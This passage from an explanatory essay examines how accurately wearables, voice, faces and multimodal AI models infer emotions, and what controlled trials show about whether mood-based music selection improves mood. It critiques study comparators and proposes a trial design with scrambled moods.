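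Results vary more than this explanation suggests. *egoEMOTION* (2025) combined chest and skin sensors with glasses that recorded eye movements and other signals, and tested its models on self-reports from new people. The combined system scored 0.78 at distinguishing low from high arousal, compared with 0.64 for random guessing. For valence, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.55 for guessing. Its score was slightly higher for arousal, but it improved on guessing more for valence.

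Other recent tests differ widely even on simple two-way choices:

- In *From Stress to Affect* (2026), models that used wearable sensors sorted new people's arousal into low and high with 54% to 79% accuracy. The result depended on which sensors and which kind of model the researchers used.
- *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026) used heart signals alone to separate pleasant from unpleasant feelings, and got 52.81% on new people.

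The heart-signal researchers also tested their system live on one of themselves, using four film clips that ranged from a Bob Ross painting tutorial to a scene from *Schindler's List*. It classified valence correctly for three of the four clips (75%), but a coin toss would get at least three right 31% of the time. The researcher's own ratings didn't always match the feeling each clip was meant to produce, so choosing a clip for its expected effect didn't guarantee a correct label.

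*Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports 53.0% accuracy in distinguishing four classes of emotion from heart signals and skin conductance together, about twice what guessing would achieve if the classes were equally common. The study repeatedly split its recordings into training and test sets, but this alone doesn't prevent the same person's data from appearing in both, so the figure may not hold for people the system wasn't trained on.

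Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Dragut and colleagues cite research that used signals from the front of the brain to look for feelings people hadn't expressed, and other researchers have used EEG to steer music in trials. But few people will wear electrodes to listen to music, so for now EEG is more useful to clinics than to streaming services.

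Signals from body sensors can be hard to interpret even if people can't fake them. Running, for example, makes people sweat whatever they feel. Supporters of these sensors often say that the signals can't be faked. *Wearables and Machine Learning for Improving Runners’ Motivation from an Affective Perspective* (Baldassarri, García de Quirós and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for DJ-Running, an app that chooses Spotify songs for runners according to the emotions it infers from a wristband.

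To train the system, Baldassarri and colleagues played eight songs to men lying still on a stretcher, two for each combination of high or low valence (pleasantness) and high or low arousal. They labelled the data recorded during each song with the emotion the song was supposed to produce, and got usable data from 25 men. Their models picked the correct emotion out of four about 27% to 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

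Baldassarri and colleagues then built four yes-or-no models, one for each emotion, and put the best of them in the app. These were right 70% to 73% of the time. Always predicting "no" would have been right 75% of the time, because three-quarters of the recordings were "no" for any given emotion. The researchers recognized this problem and chose their models by a measure called F1, which gives credit for finding the less common "yes" cases, so the models had probably learned something. They are still a weak basis for an app that estimates a runner's emotion every 30 seconds and picks music to change it.

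### Phones and listening habits

A phone can record how its owner moves, types and calls, and a music service can record every song and skip. Some systems use these records as clues to mood, although Hasan and Bunescu describe reliable real-time detection as an open problem. Collecting the records doesn't require the listener to wear or do anything. But the smartwatch study shows that habits differ so much that one person's happy walk may look like another's sad one.

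Listening history is also hard to interpret. A run of sad songs could mean that the listener is sad, likes a sad album, or has left on a playlist that the service chose. In the last case, the service would be inferring a mood from its own recommendation. Jing and colleagues' data would allow a fair test, because people reported an emotion before choosing a song. Researchers could measure how well a model predicts the reported emotion from the song, rather than the song from the emotion.

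### New people, new places

The table organizes some of these results by the factors most relevant to recommender systems. Only one of the tests was done in daily life, and its participants had agreed to talk about their feelings.

| Test | Signal | Label | Result | No better than guessing | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Tawil and colleagues | Tone of voice | Self-report | Agreement 0.03 (arousal), 0.26 (valence) | 0 | Recorded monologues |
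| Koch and colleagues | Words and voice | Self-report | Correlation 0.35 (arousal), 0.37 (contentment) | 0 | Daily life |
| *egoEMOTION* | Body sensors and glasses | Self-report | 0.78 (arousal), 0.77 (valence) | 0.64, 0.55 | Set tasks |
| Baldassarri and colleagues | Skin conductance | Song's intended emotion | 27% to 30% correct | 25% | Lying still |

In *FEEL*, the widest comparison of wearables, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 sets of skin-conductance and pulse data, always on people whose data they hadn't used for training. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cases that it finds). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

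Four of the datasets came entirely from daily life, and their best scores show how uneven performance can be.

| Dataset | People | Best F1, arousal | Best F1, valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NURSE, hospital staff at work | 15 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| LAUREATE, 13 weeks at a university | 44 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Dapper, five days of ordinary life | 88 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| ADARP, people with alcohol use disorders | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

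Arousal was much easier to predict than valence at the university and among people with alcohol use disorders, but not in the other two groups. How good a score of 0.94 is depends on how often people felt good. If 90% of the recorded hours were pleasant, a model that always predicted "pleasant" would have an F1 of 0.95 for that class. The table also lists the best result from many models and three combinations of sensors, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which would do best.

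Singh and colleagues then trained models on some datasets and tested them on others, which is the closest test to what a company does when it sells one product to everybody. Models trained on one daily-life dataset and tested on another reached at most 0.49. Oddly, models trained on daily-life data did better on laboratory data, at up to 0.79, and models trained in partly realistic settings, such as mock job interviews, reached 0.88 on daily-life data. Singh and colleagues attributed the poor result to how much daily-life data vary. Labels also mattered, since models trained on what a stimulus was supposed to make people feel reached only 0.63 when tested on what people said they felt.

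These tests also gave the models an advantage they would not have with a new wristband. Before testing, Singh and colleagues rescaled each person's measurements to that person's own lowest and highest values. A real device can do this only after someone has worn it long enough to record that range.

Accuracy can also differ between groups. In Singh and colleagues' tests, scores for arousal were only 0.50 to 0.56, whether models were tested on the sex they were trained on or the other one. For valence, models did better on the other sex, which is hard to explain and may reflect differences between the datasets. They didn't examine culture or health. For faces, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found that models perform differently on posed and spontaneous expressions. The consistent results for smiles across skin tones are encouraging,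 but a system can detect smiles equally well in two groups and still misjudge one group's feelings more often if its members smile for different reasons.

### General-purpose AI models

Multimodal language models, which can take in images, sound and video as well as text, can answer questions about feelings without special training. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tested several on video. Qwen3.5-VL scored 62.41% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61.69% on emotions that people in the video expressed. The best score on emotions that the video would evoke in a viewer was 60.09%, from Qwen3-Omni. A mood-regulating recommender could use predictions of evoked emotions to label films and songs, but these would estimate how viewers generally respond, so the system would still need another way to tell how a particular user feels at the time.

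Scores for these models also depend on how researchers read the answers. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two methods on 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing six expressions. The first method took the word the model wrote. The second asked a yes-or-no question about each expression and picked the one with the highest probability of "yes". The second method raised accuracy by an average of three percentage points across eleven models, but two models did worse with it.

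Newer models may well raise all these figures. They have an obvious advantage with words because they can process a long conversation and generate questions about it. Better readings of neutral faces are harder to imagine, because if a contented listener and a miserable one both stare blankly at a screen, the picture doesn't show how their moods differ.

### What a detector with 80% accuracy would get wrong

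Even if a detector were much better than most of these, many of its reports of low mood would be wrong, because low moods are less common than other moods. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a listener's 100 sessions involve low mood, and that the detector is right 80% of the time for both low and other moods. It would flag 26 sessions as low, of which 8 would be correct and 18 would be wrong.

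| | Flagged as low | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other moods | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detector flags 26 sessions, but only 8 of them (31%) involve low mood. A detector that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right 90 times out of 100, compared with 80 for this one.

The result depends on how common low moods are. If *p* is the share of sessions with low mood, *s* is the share of low moods that the detector catches and *c* is the share of other moods that it correctly leaves alone, then the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). For Ines, who has been low on most evenings, *p* might be 0.6. The same detector would then flag 48 low sessions and 8 others, so 86% of its flags would be correct. A service that advertised one accuracy figure could therefore be much more reliable for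 some subscribers than for others.

In a music app, most of the 18 false alarms would do little harm. A contented listener gets a cheerful song, or a calming one while trying to stay awake, and skips it. A mood-matching system might do slightly more harm, since it would play sad music to someone who wasn't sad. In the 2 missed sessions, the listener hears the usual playlist and is no worse off than without the detector.

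The same errors do more harm in a health setting. The app tells a person or their therapist 18 times that something may be wrong when it isn't. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each of the 26 flags, they would take six and a half hours, including four and a half on false alarms. People might also start to worry about ordinary tiredness, or learn to ignore the messages. The 2 missed evenings could be the ones that mattered most, especially if the clinician had come to assume that no flag meant the person was well.

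Designers can reduce false flags by accepting more missed low sessions, or the reverse. A stricter detector might catch 6 of the 10 low sessions and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. Of its 15 flags, 40% would be correct, but it would miss 4 low sessions instead of 2. That may suit a music service, but it would be a poor choice for a clinic that could check each flag easily, for instance with a short question.

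### What defenders can say

Defenders of affect inference reply that a system can be tailored to each person and can combine several signals, and that a song recommendation doesn't need to be very accurate.

Personal calibration is the most promising approach technically. If Tom always looks serious, a system with a record of his usual expression can look for changes from it. Koch and colleagues recommend personal models because speech reflects a speaker's lasting characteristics as well as passing feelings, and Quiroz and colleagues suggest a calibration phase for each new user. In Quiroz and colleagues' results, personal models did far better than the general one but may have been recognizing particular walks, so better tests are needed. Calibration also needs labels, so the service would first have to spend some time asking Tom how he feels.

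Combining signals should help when their errors are independent. Suppose a second detector, also right 80% of the time, checked the 26 flagged sessions. It would keep about 6.4 of the 8 correct flags and 3.6 of the 18 false ones, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct. But different signals often produce errors together. For example, a person hiding sadness from a friend on the phone hides it in face, voice and words at once.

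The measured gains have been smaller. In *egoEMOTION*, the average score across arousal, valence and dominance was 0.70 for the body sensors, 0.74 for the glasses and 0.75 for everything together. Singh and colleagues found that skin conductance alone gave the best result in 12 of 19 datasets for arousal and 13 of 19 for valence, although adding the pulse helped in some noisy real-life settings.

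The third answer is strong for music, because an unwanted cheerful song hurts nobody and a recommendation that is slightly better than none may be worth having. If a correct flag brings a benefit *b* and a false one does harm *k*, the detector in the example does more good than harm when 8*b* is greater than 18*k*. The benefit of a correct flag must therefore be more than 2.25 times the harm of a false one. That seems achievable if lifting a low mood matters to people and skipping a song doesn't, but it assumes that music chosen for a low mood actually lifts it.

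"Better than none" is also a generous comparison. Streaming services already recommend music without knowing anyone's mood, and they could simply ask. A model trained on self-reports can at best predict the answer the listener would have given. Inference is therefore most useful when asking is difficult, as it is for a runner, someone falling asleep, or a person with dementia who can't describe a feeling. But these people also can't easily correct a mistake, and few of the tests included anyone like them.

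A more modest design would use the estimate without assuming it is correct. *MindMirror* (2026), which describes a support system for people who work at computers, treats the label inferred from a user's face as a cue the user can edit rather than as a fact about the user's state of mind. If a flag in a music app only triggered a question, as the middle position allows, the listener could dismiss each of the 18 false alarms with one tap.

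## Does mood-based selection improve mood in controlled trials?

Detecting a listener's mood correctly is of little use if songs chosen for that mood help no more than other songs. Controlled trials can test whether they help more, but what a trial can show depends on its comparator (whatever the control group receives). If one group hears calming music picked for its mood while the other sits in silence, the first group may feel better just because it heard music.

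*Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviews research on music that software selects, adjusts or composes. It separates four questions that studies often treat as one, each of which needs its own kind of control group.

| Question | What the control group should hear |
|---|---|
| Does music help at all? | Silence, noise or speech |
| Does choosing music for the individual help more? | The same music for everyone, or music chosen for somebody else |
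| Does live adjustment help more? | Music that changes without following the listener's own signals |
| Does newly generated music help more? | Existing music, chosen equally well |

### Does music help at all?

In controlled trials, mood-based selection does improve mood on average. Researchers usually report the size of the benefit as *d*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the music group did better than about 69% of the control group.

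Venkatesan and colleagues' 2026 review of commercial apps collects meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. Some of the pooled programmes were music therapy with a trained therapist. In others, people mostly listened alone to a prescribed playlist, which is closer to what an app offers. The table lists the average reductions.

| Outcome | Programme | Trials | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
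| Heart rate | Both kinds | 61 | 3,188 | 0.46 |
| Stress, mental and physical | Music therapy | 47 | 2,747 | 0.72 |
| Anxiety | Music therapy | 32 | 1,924 | 0.36 |
| Anxiety | Listening | 21 | About 1,800 | 0.77 |
| Depression | Music therapy | 55 in both rows | 3,984 in both rows | 0.66 |
| Depression | Listening | | | 1.33 |

Listening alone did at least as well as therapy in these figures, which is encouraging for apps, although none of the meta-analyses looked at apps separately. The figure of 1.33 for depression is hard to believe, because conventional drugs and psychotherapy average only 0.3 to 0.4 in the same review. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the control groups. A drug trial can give its control group an identical-looking pill, but people know whether they are hearing music, and those who expect it to help may report that it did. *The effects of music & auditory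 beat stimulation on anxiety* (Mallik and Russo, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of people without a clinical condition in which music lowered self-reported anxiety but didn't significantly change its bodily signs.

Results can depend on what the music is compared with, even among trials of one product. MusicCare, an app used in hospitals, plays music that slows to a calm stretch and then returns to its original pace. In a trial of 309 patients undergoing medical procedures, those who heard a 20-minute programme reported less anxiety than those who had silence. A trial of 24 patients compared the music with an audiobook and found no significant difference. It was far too small to show that music and audiobooks work equally well, but it raises the possibility that any absorbing sound would help a nervous patient.

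A control condition can also make people feel worse. In *Beating stress*, Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 308 American adults with no reported psychiatric condition to 30 minutes of sound. One group heard a relaxing mix of Jhené Aiko's song "While We're Young" blended with a slow pulsing tone, another heard the pulse alone, and a third heard an unchanging tone. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, anxiety fell by 5.8 points with the music, hardly changed with the pulse, and rose by 3.3 points with the unchanging tone. More than a third of the 9.1-point gap between the music and the unchanging tone therefore came from increased anxiety in the group that heard the tone.

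Everyone in the music group heard the same song, whatever their mood. To show that mood-based selection is valuable, a company has to show that it benefits listeners more than playing them all one well-chosen song.

### Does choosing music for the individual help more?

Jin found 21 studies that met the review's criteria, with a median of 22 participants. Eight had a comparator that could separate some of the software's effect from the effect of hearing music, and all eight favoured the software. If each study had been equally likely to come out either way, all eight would favour the software once in 256 times. The results could also arise because researchers left disappointing findings unpublished, or because participants expected an effect, as someone who believes that a machine is composing music from their brainwaves would have good reason to do.

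None of the 21 studies measured expectancy, the improvement that comes from believing a treatment will work, and no independent group has replicated any specific finding. Jin rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every type of outcome. Very low is the lowest of the four grades in GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to judge how far they can rely on a body of research.

One person screened all the review's records, so selection errors are more likely than if two people had screened them independently. Jin also excluded studies whose only outcomes were self-reported, because expectancy easily affects such reports. That rule is sensible for studying the brain, but self-report is the most direct measure of mood. The rule excluded several of the trials most relevant to mood-based selection, while allowing studies of runners' footsteps and drivers' memory for a route.

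Objective measures don't settle whether people feel better, either. In one study that Jin describes, Gao and colleagues played people music derived from brain recordings of deep sleep. Delta waves, the slow brain rhythm of deep sleep, weakened, and the researchers interpreted this as part of an improvement in sleep. Two other scientists replied in print that weaker delta waves more plausibly indicate worse sleep.

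According to Jin, only one of the eight studies adequately tested whether personal choice adds to the benefit of fixed music. Yang and colleagues twice made 70 healthy adults anxious and tested whether music played during the procedure would protect them. Thirty heard music that software had generated from their own resting brain activity, 20 heard favourite music they had chosen, and 20 had silence. The second rise in anxiety was significantly smaller only in the group that heard music generated from their brain activity. This apparent advantage over favourite music is surprising, but as Jin reports it, the evidence is a significant change in one group and no significant change in the others. A direct comparison between the groups would be stronger evidence, particularly because the successful group was larger, which makes a significant result easier to get. The software also did not consider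 how the listeners felt at the time.

In another study, Sakakibara and colleagues built a system that used in-ear sensors to estimate how nostalgic a listener felt, and chose songs for 33 people based on those estimates. Songs it ranked as most nostalgic for a person improved ratings of well-being more than songs it ranked as least nostalgic. This comparator was deliberately weak, so the system could separate suitable songs from unsuitable ones but might not do better than a decent playlist that everybody hears.

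The largest study in the review lasted 12 weeks and enrolled 500 Chinese university students. Those who received personalized music reported a 25% greater reduction in stress than a group whose programme wasn't personalized. But the programme had several components, so the difference may have come from students using it more, or from another component, rather than from the choice of songs.

Taste clearly affects how people respond to music. Venkatesan and colleagues describe a study of 90 young adults in which heavy metal generally worsened people's feelings but made its fans more cheerful and serene. But ordinary recommenders can already identify heavy metal fans, so to justify asking about mood or inferring it, a service needs evidence that using mood improves on using taste alone.

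### The LUCID trials

LUCID, the Toronto company that makes the VIBE app, supplied software and music for two randomized trials in which participants' own mood ratings determined what they heard. These trials resemble a mood-regulating recommender more closely than Jin's eight studies do.

For the first, Mallik and Russo recruited 163 people taking medication for anxiety. Each listened at home for 24 minutes to one of four kinds of sound: music with beats (39 people), the same kind of music alone (36), beats alone (41) or pink noise (47). The beats come from two tones of slightly different pitch. With tones of 400 and 405 hertz, the listener hears five pulses a second, which some researchers think encourage brain rhythms linked to relaxation. Pink noise is a steady hiss with more of its energy at low pitches. In both music groups, the app chose the music from the mood people marked, as VIBE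 does.

The questionnaire distinguished cognitive anxiety, such as worry or dread, from somatic anxiety, such as trembling. Mallik and Russo also divided the participants by how anxious they generally were. The table shows how many points anxiety fell on average.

| Sound | Moderately anxious: cognitive | Moderately anxious: somatic | Highly anxious: cognitive | Highly anxious: somatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
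| Music with beats | 6.38 | 4.36 | 8.71 | 7.00 |
| Music alone | 3.35 | 3.43 | 10.13 | 8.80 |
| Beats alone | 3.13 | 1.86 | 5.72 | 4.72 |
| Pink noise | 4.42 | 2.10 | 8.65 | 6.60 |

Among the 93 moderately anxious people, music with beats reduced both cognitive anxiety (*d* = 0.49) and somatic anxiety (*d* = 0.83) more than pink noise did. Music alone reduced somatic anxiety more than noise did (*d* = 0.52). It reduced cognitive anxiety slightly less, but that difference wasn't significant. Among the 70 highly anxious people, neither kind of music did significantly better than noise.

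In the original results, adding beats to the music made a significant difference only to cognitive anxiety, and only among the moderately anxious (*d* = 0.82). Two later summaries don't match these results. Jin writes that the beats added nothing to music alone, while Venkatesan and colleagues write in the text of their 2026 review that music with beats did better than all three alternatives for both kinds of anxiety.

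Some of these results are fragile. Four kinds of sound make six pairs, and comparing each pair on two kinds of anxiety in two groups of people gives 24 comparisons. About one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if every sound worked equally well. Eight passed, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but two of the three favourable comparisons with pink noise were right at the threshold. Pink noise itself reduced cognitive anxiety among the highly anxious by more than eight points. People may have expected any sound in an anxiety study to help, or they may have calmed down during 24 minutes with their eyes closed. Mallik and Russo accept that expectancy may have played a part, and suggest measuring it with a questionnaire in future studies.

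The second trial, *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction* (Mullen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), assigned 144 moderately anxious people, again on medication, to music with beats for about 12, 24 or 36 minutes, or to 24 minutes of pink noise. Before listening, everyone rated their valence and arousal from 1 to 5, which gives 25 possible moods. LUCID had prepared a playlist for each mood at each length, 75 in all, and people in the music groups received the one that matched their ratings.

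| Group | People | Fall in cognitive anxiety | Fall in somatic anxiety | Fall in negative feelings | Fall in positive feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink noise, 24 minutes | 36 | 2.75 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| Music, 12 minutes | 41 | 4.44 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 1.71 |
| Music, 24 minutes | 33 | 5.79 | 4.12 | 3.91 | 3.15 |
| Music, 36 minutes | 34 | 4.76 | 4.03 | 5.47 | 0.26 |

All three music groups did significantly better than the noise group on both kinds of anxiety. At 24 minutes, *d* was 0.72 for cognitive anxiety and 0.71 for somatic anxiety. These effect sizes fit the noise group's two anxiety figures in the paper's table, but one passage of the paper swaps those figures. For cognitive anxiety, the table gives a gap between the 24-minute groups of 5.79 − 2.75 = 3.04 points, which is 0.72 when divided by their combined standard deviation of 4.21. The swapped figure would give about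 1.02.

Negative feelings, such as distress, fell more in every music group than in the noise group. Positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, fell in all four groups, with no significant differences between them. This may be ideal for someone who wants to calm down before bed, but it would be a poor result for an app that promises to lift a low mood.

The only clear benefit of longer listening was that 36 minutes reduced negative feelings significantly more than 12 minutes did. Mullen and colleagues had planned to include noise groups of all three lengths, but in a pilot study only half the people assigned to 36 minutes of pink noise spent long enough on the study to have heard it all, and one participant reported nausea and dizziness. The trial therefore compared 36 minutes of music with 24 minutes of noise, so part of the 36-minute music group's advantage could come from the extra time spent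 sitting quietly.

LUCID has a commercial interest in both trials. The 2026 paper lists LUCID Therapeutics among its affiliations, and Mallik and Russo are authors of both papers, so the second trial isn't an independent replication. Mullen and colleagues registered their trial retrospectively, whereas registering in advance commits researchers to the outcomes they will report. Mallik and Russo also entered the official trial registry late, but they had filed their hypotheses publicly before recruiting anyone. Neither paper reports a measure of how much participants expected to benefit.

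More importantly, neither trial tested mood-based selection. Everyone in a music group received music chosen for their own mood, and everyone else received noise or beats. The results suggest that 24 minutes of LUCID's music with beats calms moderately anxious people more than pink noise does, but they would look the same if the mood ratings had made no difference and all 25 playlists were equally soothing.

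### Music designed for a mood

A trial that compares one kind of music with another is more informative. In *Effects of music advertised to support focus on mood and processing speed* (Orpella, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), 196 adults heard ten minutes of sound while doing a task that tested attention and self-control. One group heard "work flow" music from Spiritune, an app that asks users how they feel and how they want to feel. Spiritune's composers designed this music to take a listener from anxious to energized. The other groups heard popular hits, a widely used "deep focus" playlist or office noise.

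According to Venkatesan and colleagues' 2026 review, mood improved more in the Spiritune group than in any of the others. Only that group got faster at the task as it went on, and the pattern held for people with better and worse mental health. Two of the comparison groups also heard music, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with noise alone, and it suggests that composers can write music that improves mood during work. However, Bowling co-authored both the trial and the review, so the evidence comes partly from people with an interest in the result.

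However, the trial assigned people to Spiritune's music at random, regardless of their mood, so the two questions that make the app a mood-regulating recommender did not affect the result.

Venkatesan and colleagues found few other trials. In January 2025 they searched for apps and identified 22 that advertised a scientific basis. Eight were associated with published experiments. Only four, AlphaBeats, LUCID, MusicCare and Spiritune, had experiments that isolated the effect of music on stress, anxiety or mood, and most of those experiments tested MusicCare. For the other 18 apps, the claim to be "science-backed" rests on research about music in general, attention, or packages that also include meditation.

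Zeng's experiment with stated moods doesn't show whether mood-based selection improves mood, because it measured how much people liked the songs. A sad listener may like a sad song that suits their mood and still feel just as sad afterward.

### Does it help to begin with the present mood?

LUCID and Spiritune both follow the iso principle, which calls for music that first matches the listener's mood and then moves away from it. This principle is the main reason a mood-shifting system would need to know the listener's current mood.

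Therapists have used the principle since treating Second World War veterans, but few studies have tested it directly. Mullen and colleagues, whose trial relied on it, call the supporting evidence limited. They cite an older study that found larger reductions in pain and tension with this kind of sequence, and a case study of a therapist's work, which had no control group and so can't show that the order of the music mattered.

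Starcke, Mayr and von Georgi ran a more direct test in 2021, which Venkatesan and colleagues summarize. They made people sad in the laboratory, then played some of them a sad song followed by a happy one and played the others two happy songs. Sadness eased more in those who heard the sad song first, and the effect took as little as five minutes. This supports the principle of matching the listener's mood first, because both groups heard music and the group that improved less heard twice as many happy songs.

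The experiment tests only half of the principle, though. The music went from sad to happy in a single step, so the result supports starting with music that matches the listener's mood but doesn't show whether small steps work better than a large one. The result may also reflect contrast, because a happy song may sound happier after a sad one. And the sadness had an obvious cause, since a researcher had induced it a few minutes earlier, so the result may not apply to a low mood that has lasted all week.

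It is also unclear whether order matters in MusicCare's sequences. In one study, adding four sessions to standard care reduced anxiety in people with chronic back pain (*d* = 0.80), but the comparison group received standard care without music. Another experiment, with 28 people, compared the app's sequence with the music each person liked most and least. The sequence reduced anxiety more in one part of the experiment, but mood didn't differ significantly. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that nobody has isolated the effect of the trajectory in these products. Researchers would need to play the same pieces in a different order to do that.

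It would be easy to test whether the order of the songs matters. Five songs can be played in 120 orders, and a listener who doesn't know the theory has no reason to think that one order is the treatment and another is the control. If the planned order improved mood no more than a shuffled one, companies could still sell calming playlists, but they would lose their best reason for asking anxious people to listen to tense music first.

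### Does live adjustment help more?

Jin thinks a closed loop, in which the listener's signals keep changing the music, could have an effect that fixed music can't have. Someone who hears the music respond to their own brain or heart signals may learn to control them. The best comparator for testing this differs only in the connection between the listener's signals and the music.

Takabatake and colleagues tested ten adults. They played classical music under white noise that became quieter when alpha waves, a brain rhythm associated with relaxed wakefulness, grew stronger. In the control sessions, the same people heard the same music with noise that rose and fell regardless of their alpha waves. Alpha waves were stronger when the noise responded to them. Jin regards this as the strongest design in the review, and researchers could use it to study mood. This study measured brain activity and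 mental performance, so it does not show whether anyone felt better.

Research on AlphaBeats, an app that makes a user's favourite music sound clearer when alpha waves are relatively strong, suggests that mood-based selection might not improve mood. In one study, 50 people attended 15 sessions over four weeks. One group trained with alpha feedback, another trained with feedback on a different brain rhythm, and a third heard music without feedback. Alpha activity rose by 10% in the first group, and the increase was still there three months later. People in that group were more than twice as likely to call the training relaxing, but measures of stress, relaxation and sleep didn't differ significantly. Two smaller studies, with 13 and 41 athletes, found no significant effect on mood.

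Other results are more favourable. In a study of 16 workers with stress complaints, Fedotchev reported that stress fell more when the music followed their brain activity than when it didn't. Another system played music faster and louder as the listener's heart sped up, and people controlled their bodily arousal better with it than with a recorded playlist. But a plain tone whose pitch followed the heartbeat worked about as well, so these listeners seem to have benefited from information about their own bodies, whether it came through music or a tone.

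*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most closely resembles a streaming service. The researchers wanted to produce chills, the goosebumps that accompany intense musical pleasure. Participants first listened to three of their own favourite songs and three chosen by someone else, while in-ear sensors recorded their brain activity. From these recordings, the researchers built two models for each person, one that predicted pleasure from the sound of a song and one that estimated it from brain activity.

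The system then ranked 7,225 Japanese chart songs and made four playlists for each person, two with songs it predicted the person would enjoy and two with songs it predicted they wouldn't. In each pair, one playlist followed the original ranking. For the other, the system updated the ranking after every song based on the listener's brain activity. Twenty people completed the comparison.

| Playlist | Average number of chills | Pleasure (0–100) | Felt less stressed (0–100) |
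|---|---|---|---|
| Songs they should enjoy, updated live | 10.5 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| Songs they should enjoy, not updated | 9.5 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Songs they shouldn't enjoy, not updated | 6.3 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| Songs they shouldn't enjoy, updated live | 4.9 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

Comparing the first two rows tests whether the brain signal helped. The updated playlist scored higher, but the difference wasn't significant for chills, pleasure, stress or any other rating. For pleasure, the gap was 9.4 points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 22.5), which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The only measure that clearly favoured the updated playlist was pleasure as estimated from brain activity. The system had used that estimate to pick the songs, so it isn't independent evidence that the updated playlist worked better.

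Kondoh and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion, because the updated playlist significantly beat the unenjoyable playlists on more ratings than the fixed one did. But counting each playlist's significant wins over the unenjoyable ones can't settle which of the two is better. The averages favor the updated playlist, and a larger trial might well show that live updates help. For now, a model of the listener's taste seems to account for most of the benefit.

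The same circularity affects the study in Jin's review that most resembles a complete mood-regulating system. Miyamoto and colleagues built software that estimated emotion from brain activity and composed music to lead 20 people from their current emotion towards a target. The software worked better with the estimate than without it, which is close to the right comparison. But the objective outcome Jin lists is emotion predicted from brain activity, which the software had also used to steer the music.

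### Does newly generated music help more?

There is very little evidence on whether software that composes music can improve mood. Only three of Jin's 21 studies used a model that had learned to compose from existing music. In principle, composing software could fill the gaps in a catalogue by making a song for any point on the mood plane, and it could produce endless new material so that listeners wouldn't tire of it.

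In one study, people in a driving simulator remembered routes better with generated music that adapted to the road than with ordinary music or silence. The music was newly composed and adjusted live, so the study can't show which of these helped. It also measured memory and navigation, which a driver may care about more than mood.

Wang and colleagues tested generated music more directly. They tired out 75 students, then played them one of three kinds of music or nothing. Two kinds were made by converting recorded brain activity into notes according to fixed rules, and the third was ordinary music. All three reduced fatigue, and music made from the brain activity of people playing games reduced it most. The software didn't tailor the music to each student's mood, so the study didn't test personalized selection.

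New music also has the disadvantage that nobody has memories attached to it. One woman in DeNora's interviews calmed herself with music that recalled her father's piano playing, and a newly composed song could not have calmed her in the same way. A fair trial would therefore have to compare generated music with songs people know and love, as well as with unfamiliar recordings.

### A trial with scrambled moods

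A fairly simple trial could test mood-based selection. Everyone would use the same app and song library, report their mood in the same way and ask for the same target, such as calm. The app would choose songs for half of the participants based on their own reported mood, and for the rest it would secretly use another participant's. It would otherwise work identically for both groups.

LUCID's 2026 trial had 25 playlists of each length, so the researchers could have given some listeners a playlist meant for a different mood instead of pink noise. Neither group would then have had an obvious reason to think it had received the lesser treatment. Zeng's participants rated songs without knowing which system had chosen them, so it is practical to keep listeners from knowing which kind of playlist they received.

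Anxious people tend to have similar moods, and if 40% of participants marked the same square, at least 16% of random swaps would give someone the playlist they would have received anyway. The researchers could prevent this by swapping only between people with very different moods, but the control group would then get music that fitted unusually badly, as in the nostalgia study, and the app might do better only because the alternative was poor. A third group should therefore hear one fixed playlist, perhaps the one made for the most common mood. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the mood rating makes any difference, and comparing the first and third would show whether it is worth asking for.

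The trial would also have to be larger than LUCID's. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of *d* between groups at the 5% threshold, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. Detecting a difference of 0.7, like the one between music and noise, takes only 32 people per group. But all the groups in this trial would hear soothing music, so the extra benefit of selection is likely to be smaller. If *d* is 0.2, each group needs about 390 people, or nearly 1,200 in total. That would be expensive for a university laboratory, but a streaming service could run the trial among volunteers in a week at little expense.

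Participants should say beforehand how much they expect the app to help, and guess afterwards whether it used their own rating. A tense listener who hears slow, bleak music from the first bar may work out that something is wrong, so the researchers need to know how often this happens. It would be honest to tell everyone at the start that the app might ignore their rating. Jin recommends this general type of control and proposes a trial comparing software with a human expert who chooses music for the same person. That would show whether software adds anything to what a skilled therapist can do.

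None of the eight studies that Jin singles out compared existing songs chosen to fit listeners' stated mood with songs the same app chose for the wrong mood. If every group in such a trial improved equally, a service could stop asking for or inferring moods without any loss to its listeners. If the correctly matched group improved most, supporters of mood-based selection could say how much listeners benefit from telling an app their mood.

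## What happens in everyday use

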